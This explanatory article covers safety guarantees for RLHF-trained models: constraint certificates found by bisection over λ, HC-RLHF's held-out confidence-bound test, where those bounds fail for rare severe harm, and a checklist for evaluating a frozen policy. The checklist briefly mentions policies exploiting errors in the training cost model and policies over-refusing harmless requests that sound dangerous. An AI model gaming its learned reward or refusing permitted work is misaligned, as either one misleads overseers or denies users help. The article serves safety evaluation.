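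$$\text{true shortfall}\;\le\;\epsilon+\frac{LR}{T+1}$$

The second term bounds the last shortfall on the learned scores. With this step size, λ never overshoots its best value, so the shortfall shrinks at every step, and the first T + 1 shortfalls, each divided by L, add up to at most R. The last is the smallest, so it can't exceed LR/(T + 1). The true shortfall can be larger by at most ε.

Suppose ε = 0.1, L = 1 and R = 2. The bound is 0.1 + 2/100 = 0.12 after 99 updates and 0.102 after 999. Only better data can bring it below 0.1, however many updates are run, and halving ε takes about four times as many comparisons.

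The paper's second algorithm deals with the remaining error by asking for more than the limit requires. It raises the minimum from J_min to J_min + ε, then finds λ by bisection:

1. Find a policy whose learned score exceeds the raised minimum. If there is none, stop and report that no policy has a certificate.
2. Use that policy to compute an upper bound on λ. The search range runs from 0 to this bound.
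3. Try the midpoint. If its policy reaches the raised minimum, make it the new upper end; otherwise make it the new lower end.
4. Repeat, and return the policy at the upper end.

Every upper end reaches J_min + ε on the learned scores, so its true score is at least J_min whenever the learned scores are within ε of the true ones. Ten halvings narrow a range of 2 to about 0.002. In exchange, there is some loss on the main objective. The bound on that loss includes Rε for the first algorithm and 2Rε for the second, a term for errors in the objective's own score, and a search error that soon becomes negligible.

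Wachi and colleagues had already given bounds on near-optimality and constraint violations for SACPO. Latham and Moharrami add a convergence rate for the search. Their theorem bounds only the average score of the new policy's own responses over a known set of prompts, whereas PreSa's lemma concerns labels on stored segments. They state that the theorem gives no guarantee for a single prompt, a single response or a change in the kinds of prompts people send.

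### What the simulation measured

Latham and Moharrami first checked the theory on artificial data with 100 prompts, ten responses per prompt and known true scores. As the number of comparisons grew to 3,000, the constraint violation and the loss on the objective fell to nearly zero.

Their simulation with real preferences used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. It constrained helpfulness, so the guarantee would protect a minimum level of helpfulness but would not limit harm. A fixed language encoder turned each prompt and answer into 768 numbers, and linear models learned the two scores from the comparisons. The reference policy's probabilities for the two stored answers to each prompt depended on the likelihood Alpaca-7B assigned to each answer. The researchers set the minimum by requiring 70 per cent of the possible improvement in the learned helpfulness score.

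| Learned score | Reference policy, training pairs | New policy, training pairs | New policy, test pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness (minimum −0.647) | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |

Both scores improved, and the test results are close to the training results, so the search for λ generalized to new pairs from the same dataset. But both scores come from learned linear models, so the table cannot show whether those models misjudged helpfulness or safety. Latham and Moharrami say that the figures do not measure true welfare.

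The theorems do not cover this experiment either, because it used an adaptive step size, its stored answers did not come from the constructed reference policy, and its final policy used the average of λ over all steps instead of the last value. The bound would also have been too loose to be useful. The main formula for ε contains a factor that grows exponentially with the norm of the fitted parameters, which was about 116. The formula therefore gives its maximum value of twice that norm, about 232, while the shortfall being tested was 0.24. A useful certificate would need much smaller parameters or a sharper bound.

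### Testing the finished model on held-out prompts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* takes a more direct approach, which doesn't require the training to behave well. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and uses them only to test the finished model:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train a candidate model with a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the cost to its average.
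3. Let the candidate answer the safety-test prompts, and score the answers with the cost model.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and leave the developer to decide whether to go back to an earlier model.

For m test answers with average cost C̄ and standard deviation s, the upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

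$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here δ is the acceptable probability of error. Take the model from the start of this section, with costs of −2 and 20 and an average of −0.9, and let δ = 0.1. If 2 of 40 test answers have a cost of 20, U is about 0.10 and the model fails a limit of 0. If 5 of 100 do, U is about −0.28 and the model passes. This result is correct because the model's true average is below the limit, but 5 per cent of its answers are still severely harmful. A confidence bound on the average accounts for sampling error but does not rule out rare, severe harm.

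A run is guaranteed to have at most a δ probability of returning a model whose average cost is above the limit. With δ = 0.1, this does not mean that a returned model has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If nearly all candidates were unsafe, most of the few that passed could be unsafe too.

The t-test also assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is usually reasonable for large samples but can be badly wrong when harm is rare and extreme. Suppose 99.5 per cent of answers have a cost of −2 and the rest have a cost of 500. The true average is 0.51, which is above the limit. But 61 per cent of samples of 100 answers contain no harmful answers, and all of these pass, so the error rate is at least 61 per cent instead of 10. The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which requires only a known range of costs. But in the earlier example with costs between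 −2 and 20, the model would need about 690 test answers to pass, compared with about 50 for the t-test.

In the main check of the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1 and a limit of 0. No run returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, this rules out failure rates above about 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which narrowly supports the claim. However, all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked, but not whether the test would catch an unsafe candidate.

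A second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, with 4,000 prompts reserved for the safety test, and limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each limit was tried only once. The extra caution didn't make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness 55 per cent of the time and Safe RLHF's 30 per cent. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29 per cent.

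HC-RLHF accounts for the limited number of test prompts but assumes the learned cost is correct. The theorem from Latham and Moharrami accounts for errors in the learned score but assumes that the program has access to all the prompts. HC-RLHF's cost model is a particular weakness because it was trained on comparisons without safety labels, so its zero point doesn't mark a boundary that people had judged. Neither guarantee holds if people start sending different prompts.

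### A checklist for a trained policy

A developer can combine these methods into one procedure, choosing the prompts and the judge before computing a confidence bound. The bound means little if the prompts are old or the judge is the training cost model.

1. Freeze the policy and collect fresh behaviour. For a language model, use prompts that played no part in training, in choosing λ or in picking the version to release. For a robot or a car, run the policy and record whole trajectories, since stored segments don't show where its own actions lead. If it fails and the developer retrains it, the next test needs new data and a smaller δ. Ten separate tests at δ = 0.1 could give an unsafe policy up to a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once.

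2. Use a judge that did not take part in training. People are the best choice for a sample, and a different model can cover the rest once its verdicts match theirs. The judge needs the definition of harm on which the limit is based. The sample should include plenty of answers that the training cost model rated as clearly safe, because exploited errors will be among them.

3. Compare the upper confidence bound with the limit, not the average itself. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the limit can be a share of unsafe answers. With 10 unsafe answers out of 500, the measured share is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3.4 per cent. A policy with a limit of 3 per cent would therefore fail until a larger sample gave a lower bound.

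4. Examine the worst cases separately. Report the average cost of the worst few per cent, and set a separate limit on severe harm. When a test finds no severe cases in n independent answers, the 95 per cent upper bound on their rate is about 3/n. So 300 clean answers rule out rates above 1 per cent, and ruling out one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Break the results down by type of harm too, so that good results on insults can't hide bad ones on weapons.

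5. Repeat the test under changed conditions, such as new attack methods and unfamiliar topics for a chatbot, or different traffic and weather for a car. Compute a separate bound for each condition instead of pooling them. If λ came from a small set of prompts, as in LARA, estimate it again on the new ones, because Chittepu and colleagues warn that a mismatch between calibration prompts and real use can affect it. Include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a policy that refuses them may meet every safety limit and still be of little use.
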